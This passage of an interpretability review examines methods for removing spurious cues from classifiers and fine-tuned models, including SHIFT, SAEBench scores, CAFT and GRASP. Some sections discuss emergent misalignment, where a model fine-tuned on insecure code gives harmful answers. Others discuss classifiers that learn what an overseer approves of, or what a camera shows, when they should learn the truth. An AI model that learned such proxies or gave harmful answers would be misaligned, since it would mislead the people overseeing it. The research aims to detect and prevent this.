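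Marks and colleagues also compared the person's choices with a "skyline", which uses gender labels to choose the 55 latents on the list that contribute most to predicting gender. It had the same profession accuracy as SHIFT, and they concluded that their judgments were close to the best possible. But these two sets of 55 also share at least 43 latents, so similar results were likely. The skyline's lower worst-group accuracy is hard to interpret because the reported figure is 62.9%, while its other two figures imply that no group in a balanced set could be below about 68%. Some of the other worst-group figures also don't exactly fit the formula, although the discrepancies are much smaller, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

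The comparison with neurons supports SAEs more clearly. Marks and colleagues tried to run SHIFT on individual neurons but gave up because almost none were interpretable. They also asked people to rate the interpretability of latents and neurons from 0 to 100. The latents most influential in the biographies task averaged 81.5, and the most influential neurons averaged 36.0. The raters were machine-learning researchers interested in AI safety, so other people might have found both latents and neurons harder to interpret.

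Using gender labels to choose which neurons to ablate removed the need to interpret them, but worst-group accuracy was still only 41.5% on Pythia-70M. On Gemma-2-2B it was 5.6%, lower than for the unmodified classifier. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in gender are also useful for profession. The comparison somewhat favored latents, however, because it ablated equal numbers of each. In the paper's grammar experiments, it took around 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance, while about 100 latents explained most of it.

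These results show that latents are a better unit to edit than neurons. It is less clear whether editing latents is better than methods that don't edit individual units, because the table includes only one such method and its results were fairly close.

### Concept bottleneck probing

Concept bottleneck probing lets the classifier use only what someone has listed as relevant, whereas SHIFT deletes what is irrelevant. The technique comes from work on medical images, and Marks and colleagues adapted it to text. They chose twenty keywords, ten related to nursing (such as "hospital", "triage" and "medication") and ten related to academia (such as "tenure", "dissertation" and "grant").

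The language model processes each keyword, and its activation vector, minus the average over all the keywords, becomes a concept vector $c_i$. If $\bar{x}$ is the averaged activation vector of a biography, the probe receives only the twenty similarities

$$q_i = \frac{\bar{x}^{\top}c_i}{\lVert \bar{x}\rVert\,\lVert c_i\rVert}, \qquad i=1,\dots,20.$$

A logistic regression trained on the ambiguous set makes the prediction from these numbers. The method needs no gender labels, no SAE and no one to read latents. On Pythia-70M it reached a worst-group accuracy of 67.7%, about 8 points below SHIFT without retraining and 21 points below SHIFT with retraining. On Gemma-2-2B it reached 86.7%, far better than SHIFT without retraining and about 6 points worse than SHIFT with retraining.

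The remaining errors on Pythia-70M probably come from the concept vectors. A small model's vector for "nurse" may contain an association with women, which the probe could use. The gender score of 60.1% is consistent with this. On Gemma-2-2B, the gender score was 50.1%, so the larger model seems to represent the keywords and gender more separately.

Listing what is relevant has an advantage when the confound is unknown. If all the nurses' biographies came from one website, the twenty similarities would exclude most traces of the website, even if nobody had noticed them. SHIFT would remove those traces only if a latent for them appeared on the list and the reader recognized it as suspicious. But a keyword list discards relevant evidence that its author didn't think of, requires a task that someone can describe in a few words, and never reveals what the confound was. With SHIFT, the user can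 learn that the classifier relied on gender, which is useful to know before collecting more data.

### The judgment that replaces the labels

The ambiguous set fits gender as well as it fits profession, so the preference for profession must come from a person. SHIFT gets it from a person's judgments of 67 latents, and concept bottleneck probing gets it from the choice of twenty words. Both methods work without labels, but they still rely on a person's knowledge in another form.

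Gender labels for the ambiguous set would not have helped, because they would only repeat the profession labels. A program could easily have produced them from the pronouns, but the training data would still lack people who break the pattern. Without such people, a classifier that relies on gender makes no mistakes on the ambiguous set, so methods that learn from a classifier's mistakes don't work either.

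Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT works even if the user doesn't know the unwanted signal beforehand. The procedure doesn't require this knowledge, but the researchers had it because they built the dataset around gender. Gender is also unusually easy to recognize as a confound, because it has a familiar name, it appears in words like "she", and most people would agree that it shouldn't decide whether someone is a nurse. Anyone who read twenty biographies from the ambiguous set would probably notice that all the nurses were women. The experiment is therefore good evidence that latents can help remove a known confound, but weak evidence that they can help discover an unknown one.

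Judging relevance becomes harder when the property is less familiar. A latent for university names could reflect real evidence that someone is a professor, or it could reflect where the biographies came from. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that different people may label a latent differently, but they don't report whether a second reader would have chosen the same 55 latents. In their rating study, people often described a latent by its topic and overlooked its grammatical pattern, which would be a serious problem for a confound like final punctuation. In an automated version of the experiment, which researchers use to score SAEs, a language model judges relevance.

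A convincing test with an unexpected confound would need one group of people to plant the confound and another to look for it. The searchers would know the task but not the confound, and some datasets would contain no confound, so that false alarms would count against them. The planted confounds should include some that few people would guess, such as the website a text came from, and some for which the SAE has no clean latent. For comparison, a second group of searchers would spend the same amount of time reading training examples or questioning a language model about them. The planters would keep the balanced data to themselves and use it at the end to compare worst-group accuracy.

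### Classifiers that behave identically

In practice, the obvious fix for the biographies classifier is to collect biographies of male nurses and female professors. *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects* proposes the rule that if a bad behavior is easy to elicit and detect, interpretability is unlikely to beat the best ordinary machine-learning methods. By that rule, SHIFT is a poor choice when counterexamples are available. Marks and colleagues chose this problem as a stand-in for cases where nobody can collect or label the counterexamples.

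One such case arises when the classes come from different sources, for example when all the images of a disease come from one hospital. Another may arise when advanced language models are trained on human feedback. If people can reliably judge only easy cases, "the overseer approves" and "the behavior is good" may predict the training reward equally well. More labels of the same kind would not separate the two, because the labels record approval. Marks and colleagues argue that a signal is a problem because nobody intended the model to use it, and that methods should not depend on it predicting less well than the intended signal.

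Marks (2024), in *Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers*, turned this idea into a formal problem. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviorally identical on a distribution of inputs $D_a$ if

$$C_1(u) = C_2(u) \quad \text{for all } u \sim D_a.$$

The two classifiers disagree on some inputs from a broader distribution $D$, where one of them is more accurate. The problem is to work out which one, given a description of the task and samples from $D_a$ only. Researchers may examine the classifiers' activations and use other unlabeled text, but not labeled examples on which the classifiers disagree. In the "hard" version, they have no task inputs from outside $D_a$. In the "relaxed" version, they can see such inputs without labels. The biographies experiment differs slightly because it has one suspect classifier instead of a pair.

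To show why this matters, Marks describes an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. People train a classifier to report whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which they trust the camera. In those cases, a classifier that learned "the camera shows the diamond" would give the same answers as one that learned "the diamond is there". They would differ only if someone tampered with the camera. Marks thinks latents could help, because the first classifier has to rely on information about cameras and the second doesn't.

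He is much less hopeful about a classifier of factual statements that learns what smart people believe instead of what is true. He expects the reading step to fail completely, because a latent for "true" and a latent for "true according to smart humans" could look the same to a reader. Choosing between latents would then be as hard as the problem SHIFT was meant to replace, choosing between classifiers. The wrong rule in the biographies, by contrast, used a concept that was obviously out of place.

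A commenter on the post questioned whether the experiment counts as the hard version, because the researchers trained and interpreted the SAEs on the Pile, which presumably contains male nurses and female professors. Marks replied that they could have interpreted a latent for female pronouns using the ambiguous set alone. The only alternative interpretation would be that it responds to female pronouns when they refer to nurses, which he considered a rather crazy hypothesis.

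The reply addresses how the latents are interpreted better than how they are trained. In the Pile, women and nurses often appear separately, which encourages an SAE trained on it to represent them with different latents. Training only on the ambiguous set would encourage this much less, since a single latent for "female nurse" could represent the same texts more sparsely. General text therefore probably provides some of the separation that the task data lacks. The problem allows the use of other unlabeled text, but this dependence suggests that SHIFT will work less well when the confound and the intended label rarely appear separately in general text either.

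### Specialized SAEs

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tested whether SHIFT improves when the SAE is given extra training on text related to the subject. They used five biographies as a query to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text from the Pile, then continued training ordinary SAEs for Pythia-70M on that text. These "specialized" SAEs had 908 latents active above a small threshold, compared with 602 for the ordinary ones.

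Worst-group accuracy before retraining rose from 76.0% to 88.5%, which is the paper's main result for this task. After retraining, it was 89.5% with the specialized SAEs and 89.0% with the ordinary ones. The specialized SAEs therefore made retraining nearly unnecessary but hardly improved the final classifier. This is a small practical gain, since retraining a probe takes very little compute.

Muhamed and colleagues also changed how the latents were chosen, not only the SAE. They ranked the latents using gender labels from the balanced set instead of having a person read them, tried ablating between 1 and 200, and kept the number that gave the best profession accuracy on development data. The figures for the ordinary SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgment, so some of the 12.5-point gain may come from the labels and the tuning. Because the method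 needs gender labels, the result doesn't apply to a user who has no confound labels.

A second experiment shows more about SHIFT's limits. Muhamed and colleagues cut the ordinary SAEs to 4,096 latents, an eighth of their original size, to imitate an SAE that lacks many of the relevant concepts. Worst-group accuracy fell to 48.6%, and retraining raised it only to 57.1%. The gender score after retraining was 68.8%, so the probe was still using gender information that the remaining latents didn't capture. When they trained the smaller SAEs further on the retrieved text, worst-group accuracy rose to 78.8%, and to 88.5% with retraining.

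SHIFT can therefore fail badly when the SAE lacks latents for the confound, and retraining won't fix this. A user without balanced data might not notice the failure, because the classifier can still perform well on the ambiguous set. Removing seven eighths of the SAE's latents is an extreme test, but even a full SAE could lack latents for a rare confound.

### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, replaced SHIFT's estimates of indirect effects with a simpler calculation. Their method, CircuitLasso, uses the SAE at a single layer and averages each latent over the tokens of a biography. It then trains a sparse linear classifier on the averages $\bar z$, with weights $w$ that minimize

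$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y,\, w^{\top}\bar z) + \lambda \lVert w\rVert_1.$$

A person inspects the latents with the largest weights and zeroes those related to gender. The classifier uses only the latents, not the reconstruction error, so gender information in the error can't reach it. SHIFT, by contrast, passes the error on to the rest of the model.

CircuitLasso's calculation is much faster than SHIFT's because it needs no gradients through the language model. On Gemma-2-9B, it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, and on the two smaller models it was seven to eight times as fast. These times exclude reading the latents, which probably takes longer. CircuitLasso selected 59 latents on Gemma-2-9B and SHIFT selected 71, so the amount of reading was similar. The faster calculation saves at most 13 minutes per classifier, which is little for one but could add up over many.

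Yin and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on three models:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
| Linear probing on SAE latents | 70.0 | 87.5 | 91.0 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
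| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

The Pythia-70M figures for SHIFT and concept bottleneck probing are the same as in the original paper, so they don't look like an independent replication. The Gemma results are new and confirm that SHIFT works well after retraining and poorly before it. On both Gemma models, some methods scored slightly higher than the classifier trained on balanced data, which suggests that differences of about a point are noise. CircuitLasso is therefore as accurate as SHIFT, but not clearly more accurate.

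The simpler methods caught up as the models grew. Concept bottleneck probing was 21 points behind the best retrained method on Pythia-70M, 6 points behind on Gemma-2-2B, and level with it on Gemma-2-9B. Linear probing on SAE latents followed the same pattern, but it also zeroed the irrelevant latents, and the paper gives few details of how it differed from retrained CircuitLasso. The concept bottleneck result weakens the case for SAEs more, because that method doesn't use one. Its twenty keywords took minutes to write, and on the largest model it worked as well as reading and ablating dozens of latents.

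Three models and one confound are too few to establish a trend. The keywords also suit this task particularly well, since nursing and academia have distinctive vocabularies. A task without such vocabulary might still favor SHIFT. Yin and colleagues, like the researchers before them, knew they were looking for gender, so their experiment doesn't test SHIFT's ability to show the user an unexpected cue, which concept bottleneck probing can't do.

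## Automating and scoring confound removal

SHIFT needs a person to read dozens of latents for each classifier, so running it on hundreds of SAEs would be impractical. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues automated SHIFT in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024). Their main aim was to compare SAEs, which developers had mostly judged by sparsity and reconstruction error. Their Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) score measures how much a biased classifier improves when a program ablates an SAE's latents for the confound.

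### Ranking latents by attribution

The automated version uses a single SAE and applies the probe directly to its output, which makes each latent's effect easy to calculate. A probe with weights $\theta$ gives an activation the score $\theta^{\top}x$, up to a constant. Latent $j$ adds $z_j d_j$ to the activation, so it adds $z_j\,\theta^{\top}d_j$ to the score. The latent's attribution is the average difference in this contribution between two classes:

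$$I_j = (\theta^{\top}d_j)\,(\bar z_j^{\,+} - \bar z_j^{\,-}),$$

where $\bar z_j^{\,+}$ and $\bar z_j^{\,-}$ are its average activations on positive and negative examples. Suppose a latent averages 3.0 on biographies of women and 0.2 on biographies of men, and $\theta^{\top}d_j$ is 0.5. Its attribution is 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.4. Another latent averages 42 and 36, but its direction is almost at right angles to the probe's, with a product of 0.01. Its attribution is only 0.06, although a ranking by difference in means would put it first.

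SHIFT has to estimate such effects with gradients, but here the formula is exact because everything between the latent and the probe's score is linear. If the probe reads a later layer than the SAE, this calculation also needs gradients.

### The language-model judge

In the version closest to SHIFT, $\theta$ comes from the biased probe, so the top of the ranking mixes latents for gender with latents for profession. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sorts them instead of a person. For each latent, the prompt contains the five texts that activate it most, out of 10,000 web texts, and the five output tokens it promotes most. Claude summarizes both and rates from 0 to 4 how related the latent is to each concept on a list. The program then ablates the latents that Claude judges unrelated to profession.

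The judge often gave a 0 to latents that were related to a concept, so Karvonen and colleagues counted any latent that scored at least 1 as related. These misses matter because a profession latent that the judge fails to recognize gets deleted along with the gender latents.

To check the judge, the researchers labeled 60 examples themselves and revised the prompt after looking at the disagreements. The final Cohen's kappa was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if the judge and a person each labeled a quarter of the latents as gender-related, they would agree on 62.5% by chance, and a kappa of 0.44 would mean they agreed on 79%.

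The researchers considered anything above 0.4 reasonable. The figures may be somewhat inflated, since they seem to come from the same examples that guided the revisions. Without a figure for agreement between two people, it's also hard to say how much worse the judge is than a second human reader.

The judge also had an advantage over a user who doesn't know the confound, because its list of concepts included gender. Ablating whatever is unrelated to profession could work without naming gender, but this experiment doesn't test that.

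### Calculating the score

The score is the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}.$$

All three accuracies are for the intended property on the balanced set. $A_{\text{base}}$ belongs to the biased probe, $A_{\text{abl}}$ to the same probe after ablation, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ to a probe trained without the confound. With the profession accuracies from the original SHIFT experiment on Pythia-70M, this gives

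$$S = \frac{88.5 - 61.9}{93.0 - 61.9} = \frac{26.6}{31.1} \approx 0.86.$$

On the same scale, ablating neurons chosen with gender labels scores 0.44, concept bottleneck probing scores 0.69, and SHIFT with retraining scores 1.00.

Because the score uses average accuracy, it can hide a group on which the classifier is still inaccurate. It is also unstable when the biased probe's accuracy is already close to the oracle's. If the gap is 5 points, a random one-point change in accuracy moves the score by 0.2. The researchers therefore chose class pairs on which the biased probe reached at least 60% accuracy for both properties.

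This required some tuning. On the balanced set, the probe's accuracies for gender and profession can average at most 75%, because any answer for a person who breaks the pattern must be wrong about one of the two. The probe relied mostly on gender on Pythia-70M but mostly on profession on Gemma-2-2B, where its gender accuracy fell below 55% with large training batches. Smaller batches made it rely on the two more evenly. Even so, the researchers had to reverse the task on Gemma, removing profession to improve gender classification. For professors and nurses, the best SAE raised gender accuracy from 64% to 83%, while profession accuracy fell from 86% to 65%.

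This is a reasonable test of whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it is further from the practical problem, in which the user has a biased classifier and wants to remove a particular property. The original SHIFT experiment also used Gemma-2-2B, and its probe relied heavily on gender, so what a probe learns from an ambiguous set can depend on fairly minor training choices.

### The version without a judge

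Karvonen and colleagues also proposed a faster version, which takes $\theta$ from a probe trained to predict the confound itself. The latents with the largest attributions are then mostly gender latents, and the program ablates them without using a judge. This takes seconds if the activations are already stored.

However, the gender probe needs both gender labels and counterexamples, because gender labels for the ambiguous set only repeat the profession labels. The faster version therefore requires data that SHIFT's intended user lacks. Someone who had that data and both sets of labels could train a fair profession classifier directly. The original experiment used this kind of selection only as its "skyline".

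Across SAEs, scores before and after filtering by the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the fast version, which skips the judge, is a fair substitute for ranking SAEs. The correlation doesn't show that anyone could find the confound unaided, because the judge's list also included the confound. The fast score measures how cleanly an SAE separates two concepts that the experimenter has already named.

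*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) adopted this faster version for its suite of eight tests, which has become the standard way to compare SAEs. The paper explains that people and a language model both found the latents with high attributions interpretable and matched to the intended concepts, so a judge would only add cost and possible bias. Its version averages over eight pairs of classes. Four come from the biographies, with gender as the confound, and four come from Amazon reviews, where the classifier should identify the product category and the confound is whether the review is positive. Testing one SAE takes about six minutes on a consumer graphics card, after 22 minutes of setup.

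### Targeted Probe Perturbation

The SCR score needs data with two labels per text. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), from the same 2024 paper, needs only one label with several classes, such as profession. A program trains a probe for each class, ablates the latents most important to one probe, and checks whether the others still work. If $A_j$ is the accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after ablating the latents for class $i$, the score is

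$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \operatorname*{mean}_{i \neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

For example, if ablating each profession's latents lowers the accuracy of that profession's probe by 35 points and that of the other probes by 5, the score is 0.30. TPP has no confound, so it measures separation between concepts but doesn't test whether ablation repairs a biased classifier.

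The 2024 paper warns about using TPP without a judge. A randomly initialized SAE did relatively well, which the researchers attributed to about 9,000 of its latents being active at once. The model's activation vectors have only 2,304 entries.

### Do newer SAEs do better?

In the 2024 experiments, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs scored higher than the older ReLU design. On Pythia-70M, ablating latents in one TopK SAE raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%, compared with 88% when ablating latents in ReLU SAEs throughout the model.

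SAEBench compared seven SAE designs across more than 200 SAEs and ablated 20 latents for its main results. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had the best SCR scores at ordinary levels of sparsity, although they were worse at reconstruction than some other designs. A Matryoshka SAE contains nested dictionaries, each of which must reconstruct the activation on its own. This encourages the smallest dictionary to learn broad concepts such as gender.

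Most other designs scored worse as their dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a large dictionary splits a concept into many narrow latents, so that removing 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place. Ablating more latents didn't eliminate the decline for most designs, so the fixed number can't fully explain it. Another possible cause is absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For instance, a latent for words beginning with S may fail to activate on an arbitrary 5% of them.

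The Matryoshka advantage did not appear on the smaller Pythia-160M. The researchers suggest that small models represent concepts such as professions less robustly, which would make the test less informative on those models.

Two studies from 2026 report smaller gains. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) combined eight SAEs on Pythia-70M by "boosting", in which each SAE learns to reconstruct what the previous ones missed. For professors and nurses, the boosted group scored 0.066, compared with 0.047 for one large SAE with the same total number of latents. Boosting also had the higher average on the other three pairs of professions, but the confidence intervals overlap on all four pairs. A score of 0.066 means that ablation achieved less than 7% of the possible improvement.

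Combining eight separately trained SAEs did worse, at 0.021. Gadgil and colleagues think the combined SAEs contain many copies of the same gender latent, so ablating 20 latents leaves some copies active.

In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) forced each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to have an inner product of 1. On Pythia-160M, this improved the SCR score at every sparsity level. On Gemma-2-2B, standard training scored slightly higher when about 110 or fewer latents were active per token, and aligned training scored higher above that.

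### Can the score be trusted?

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined the tests in SAEBench and advises against using either SCR or TPP. Part of the audit ran the SCR score five times on each of four public SAEs, with these averages:

| Language model | Latents in the SAE | 10 ablated | 50 ablated | 500 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
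| Gemma-2-2B | 65,000 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| GPT-2 small | 32,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32,000 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

None of these SAEs achieves half of the possible improvement, even though the program uses confound labels to choose the latents. The 0.86 from the original experiment isn't directly comparable, because it came from a different language model with SAEs at many points inside it.

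Scores varied between repeated runs on the same SAE. On the larger Gemma SAE, scores from two single runs have to differ by about 0.03 for the difference to be meaningful with 10 latents ablated, and by about 0.09 with 500 ablated. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants from three random seeds each, and with 10 latents ablated, a different variant scored highest for each seed. The score distinguished very different designs more reliably, so noise alone probably doesn't explain the large differences in SAEBench.

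More seriously, higher scores don't always indicate better SAEs. With 500 latents ablated, scores fell as SAEs trained, and with 10 ablated, they fell for two of four SAEs. The 2024 paper found that scores rise with training, but most of that rise came in the first 20 million tokens. Chanin measured the trend after the first 100 million, so both findings can be right.

Chanin also used the synthetic data from SynthSAEBench, where the true features are known. With 10 latents ablated, the score correlated at 0.65 with how well an SAE had recovered those features. With 500 ablated, the correlation was −0.64. Even at 10, a perfect SAE built from the true features ranked below 11 of the 35 trained ones. This may be because a perfect SAE needs only one or two latents for the confound, so the program's remaining ablations remove latents that the classifier needs, whereas a person using SHIFT could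 stop after two.

The score does pass a basic control, since ablating arbitrary directions doesn't repair the classifier. An SAE with random weights, adjusted to have the usual number of active latents, scored −0.002, as did a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled. The intact SAE scored 0.208 under the same conditions. SAEBench similarly found that SAEs trained on a working language model scored higher than SAEs trained on a randomly initialized one, though probes on the random model also started from lower accuracy.

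These controls show that the latents contain relevant information, but comparisons with stronger methods matter more. SAEBench's charts include a baseline that treats principal components as latents. A more natural comparison is with a method that uses the confound labels to erase the concept directly, since the scoring program has those labels anyway. The 2024 paper cites several such methods but explicitly doesn't try to improve on them, and none of the later studies seems to report an SCR score for one.

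The biographies may also be too easy a test. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a forum post, argues that an SAE could succeed on them with latents that only recognize particular tokens. In the 2024 paper, ablating latents only in the SAE for the embedding, where the model represents each token without its context, raised profession accuracy on Pythia-70M from 59% to 86%. Ablating latents throughout the model raised it to 88%. This suggests that much of the task is ignoring words like "she", which a short script could delete.

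The score remains in use. Three months after Chanin's audit, *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) described a score of 1.0 as perfect removal of the bias, which an average accuracy can't establish.

### Pruning latents that look spurious

A language model can also judge latents to improve a classifier directly, without confound labels or a score for the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this in the test described earlier, which kept only the latent that o1 ranked first. Performance on shifted data improved by much less than the shift had reduced it, so irrelevant latents were probably not the main reason the SAE probes generalized badly.

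The "living room" task suggests another reason. One latent detected the phrase with an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 on French translations of the test sentences. The researchers then had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Its meaning was relevant to the task, so a judge would have good reason to keep it. Pruning latents for the wrong concept can't make a latent for the right concept work on new kinds of input.

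## Removing cues during fine-tuning and in image classifiers

SHIFT trains only a small probe and leaves the language model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model itself further on a new dataset, so an unwanted cue can end up in the weights and affect answers on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model to write insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to general questions. It did not do so when they presented the same code as teaching material. The model had apparently learned the malicious intent behind the examples along with the code, since every example contained both, as in an ambiguous set.

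### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) for this problem. They start with candidate directions in the model's activation space, which can be SAE latents or principal components. A person reads texts on which each direction is strongly active and selects the directions that seem unrelated to the intended task. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the selected directions. Throughout fine-tuning, each activation vector at the chosen layers becomes

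$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x.$$

Later layers never receive the selected concepts, so the model has to learn the task without them. After training, the researchers drop the projection and run the model normally. SHIFT, by contrast, has to ablate latents every time the classifier runs.

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) compared both versions of CAFT with their own method, GRASP, on the insecure-code problem. They asked a 32-billion-parameter model eight general questions 100 times each and counted the misaligned answers, leaving out incoherent ones. Because the training data taught the model to write vulnerable code, they measured task performance as the share of 1,000 new coding prompts on which it did so. This share was 39.9% before fine-tuning.

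| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Vulnerable code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 | 93.9 |
| CAFT with principal components | 0.5 | 84.8 |
| CAFT with SAE latents | 2.4 | 87.3 |
| Direction from labeled answers, 1 pass | 0.6 | 78.8 |
| Direction from labeled answers, 2 passes | 3.3 | 93.6 |
| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0 | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0 | 92.3 |

Principal components left about a fifth as many misaligned answers as SAE latents, but task performance was 2.5 points lower. They also require far less compute, since finding them takes one standard calculation on stored activations, while an SAE for a model this size needs a long training run. The table shows each version at only one setting, so ablating more latents might have narrowed the gap. The CAFT figures also seem to come from the original paper, so the comparison between the two CAFT versions is more reliable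 than the comparison with GRASP.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues describe both versions as "labelled". The labels used to choose directions are a person's judgments of what each direction means, as in SHIFT. These judgments are harder to make when the unwanted concept is unexpected, as emergent misalignment was.

### Finding the cue in the weights

GRASP (gradient projection of associated spurious patterns) relies on LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes each weight matrix and trains a small correction, $\Delta W$, to add to it. GRASP uses neither an SAE nor labels.

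The first step is an ordinary fine-tune. For each corrected matrix, the researchers then compute the top singular vectors of $\Delta W$, which are the two vectors of length 1 that account for the largest part of the change. The vector $v$ is the input pattern to which the correction responds most strongly, and $u$ is what it then adds to the output. Finally, they discard the first fine-tune and start again from the pretrained model. This time, they remove the part of each gradient $G$ that would rebuild the same association:

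$$G' = G - (u^{\top}Gv)\,uv^{\top}.$$

Unlike CAFT, GRASP leaves the concept available to the model during training and only keeps the model from relying on it in a new way. A model that gives financial advice, for instance, may need to represent political views to explain tax policy.

The largest part of the weight change could easily come from the task instead of the cue, so the method needs assumptions that rule this out. The cue must push the weights in the same direction in every example, though the strength can vary. The task must be varied enough to spread its pushes fairly evenly over many directions, as insecure code does because there are many kinds of vulnerability. The cue's push must also be much stronger than the task's. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect this when the pretrained model did not already associate the cue with the task, because surprising data produces large gradients.

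Let $s$ be the average strength of the cue's push, $t$ the strength of the task's average push, and $r$ the number of directions over which the task is spread. If $u^*$ and $v^*$ are the cue's true directions, then with enough data

$$|u^{\top}u^*|\,|v^{\top}v^*| \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{2t}{s\sqrt{r}}.$$

The left side is 1 when the method recovers the cue exactly. If the task's push is half as strong as the cue's and covers 25 directions, the left side is at least 0.8. If the two pushes are equally strong and the task's covers only four directions, the bound is 0, which guarantees nothing. More data would not improve these bounds, because it only reduces a separate sampling error. A second theorem shows that, under the same assumptions, the projection removes almost all of the cue's push but only a share of the task's on the order of $1/\sqrt{r}$, or about a fifth for 25 directions.

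Every nonzero correction has top singular vectors, so the calculation always returns a direction, even when there is no cue to find. The singular values measure how much of the change each pair of vectors accounts for. If the first is not clearly larger than the second, the assumptions probably fail and the user should not trust the result. In two of the three experiments, the first value averaged 2.3 and 2.8 times the second, while later values declined smoothly. But a gap between the first two values only shows that one direction dominates, which could also happen when the task is simple, so a person still has to inspect the direction or check whether removing it harms the task.

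GRASP would probably be a poor fit for the nurse and professor biographies. Telling two professions apart may take only one or two directions, and a pretrained model already associates nurses with women, so the pairing would differ little from what the model already predicts. GRASP seems better suited to broad tasks whose data is biased in an unusual way.

On insecure code, it left no misaligned answers and kept most task performance, although eight questions are a narrow test. The alternative in the table used a language model's labels to find the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, then applied the same gradient projection. This worked after one pass through the data, but misalignment returned after two, apparently because the model learned to represent the malicious persona along other directions.

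The other two experiments used a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After it was trained on 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice, 2.7% of its general answers were misaligned (about 20 in a sample of 800), compared with 0.5% (four) when it was trained with GRASP. Ablating GRASP's direction during training, as CAFT would, left 1.3% misaligned, but the model followed the medical training data more closely, scoring 2.85 out of 5 compared with 2.28 with GRASP.

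The last dataset consisted of 3,407 Reddit documents about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score for right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 0.336 to 0.473, while with GRASP it rose only to 0.397. The quality of the model's financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.99 with GRASP. GRASP can therefore reduce a political slant, but because the advice got worse with either method, the experiment is weak evidence that GRASP preserves a useful skill.

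### Fine-tuning an image model

Principal components also did nearly as well as an SAE in work on CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and captions so that an image and its description have similar vectors. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes, raises its accuracy on those photos but can lower it on unusual versions of the same classes, such as artworks. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, penalized the model for activating latents that had been inactive on the same image before fine-tuning. The model could still change how strongly it used the concepts that were already active.

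Average accuracy on four shifted versions of ImageNet was 59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning and 64.6% with the SAE penalty. Penalizing the squared size of any change in the activation vectors gave 64.5%, as did a penalty based on principal components. The SAE penalty had a larger advantage on wildlife-camera photos, where it scored 38.1 against 34.7 for the squared penalty, although its standard deviation over three runs was 1.6. Morelli and colleagues describe the gain over direct penalties as marginal and emphasize that latents show which concepts changed. They used no confound labels, but they didn't try to remove a particular cue.

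### Ablating latents in image classifiers

An SAE for images works like one for text, and people interpret a latent by looking at the images that activate it most. In *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), ablating a latent for yellow feathers changed a classifier's answer from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird, a similar species with a gray chest. But *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several latents in an aircraft classifier one at a time, and none of them changed the predicted class of any of the 50 images that activated it most. Removing a cue may therefore require ablating a group of latents, and researchers need some way to choose the group.

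In *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at a conference in April 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues used confound labels to choose which latents to ablate. They trained an SAE on the last layer of activations before the classifier's output. They then calculated each latent's correlation with a label for whether the cue was in the image, and ablated the 1% of latents with the highest correlations. They didn't have to change the classifier's weights or interpret the latents.

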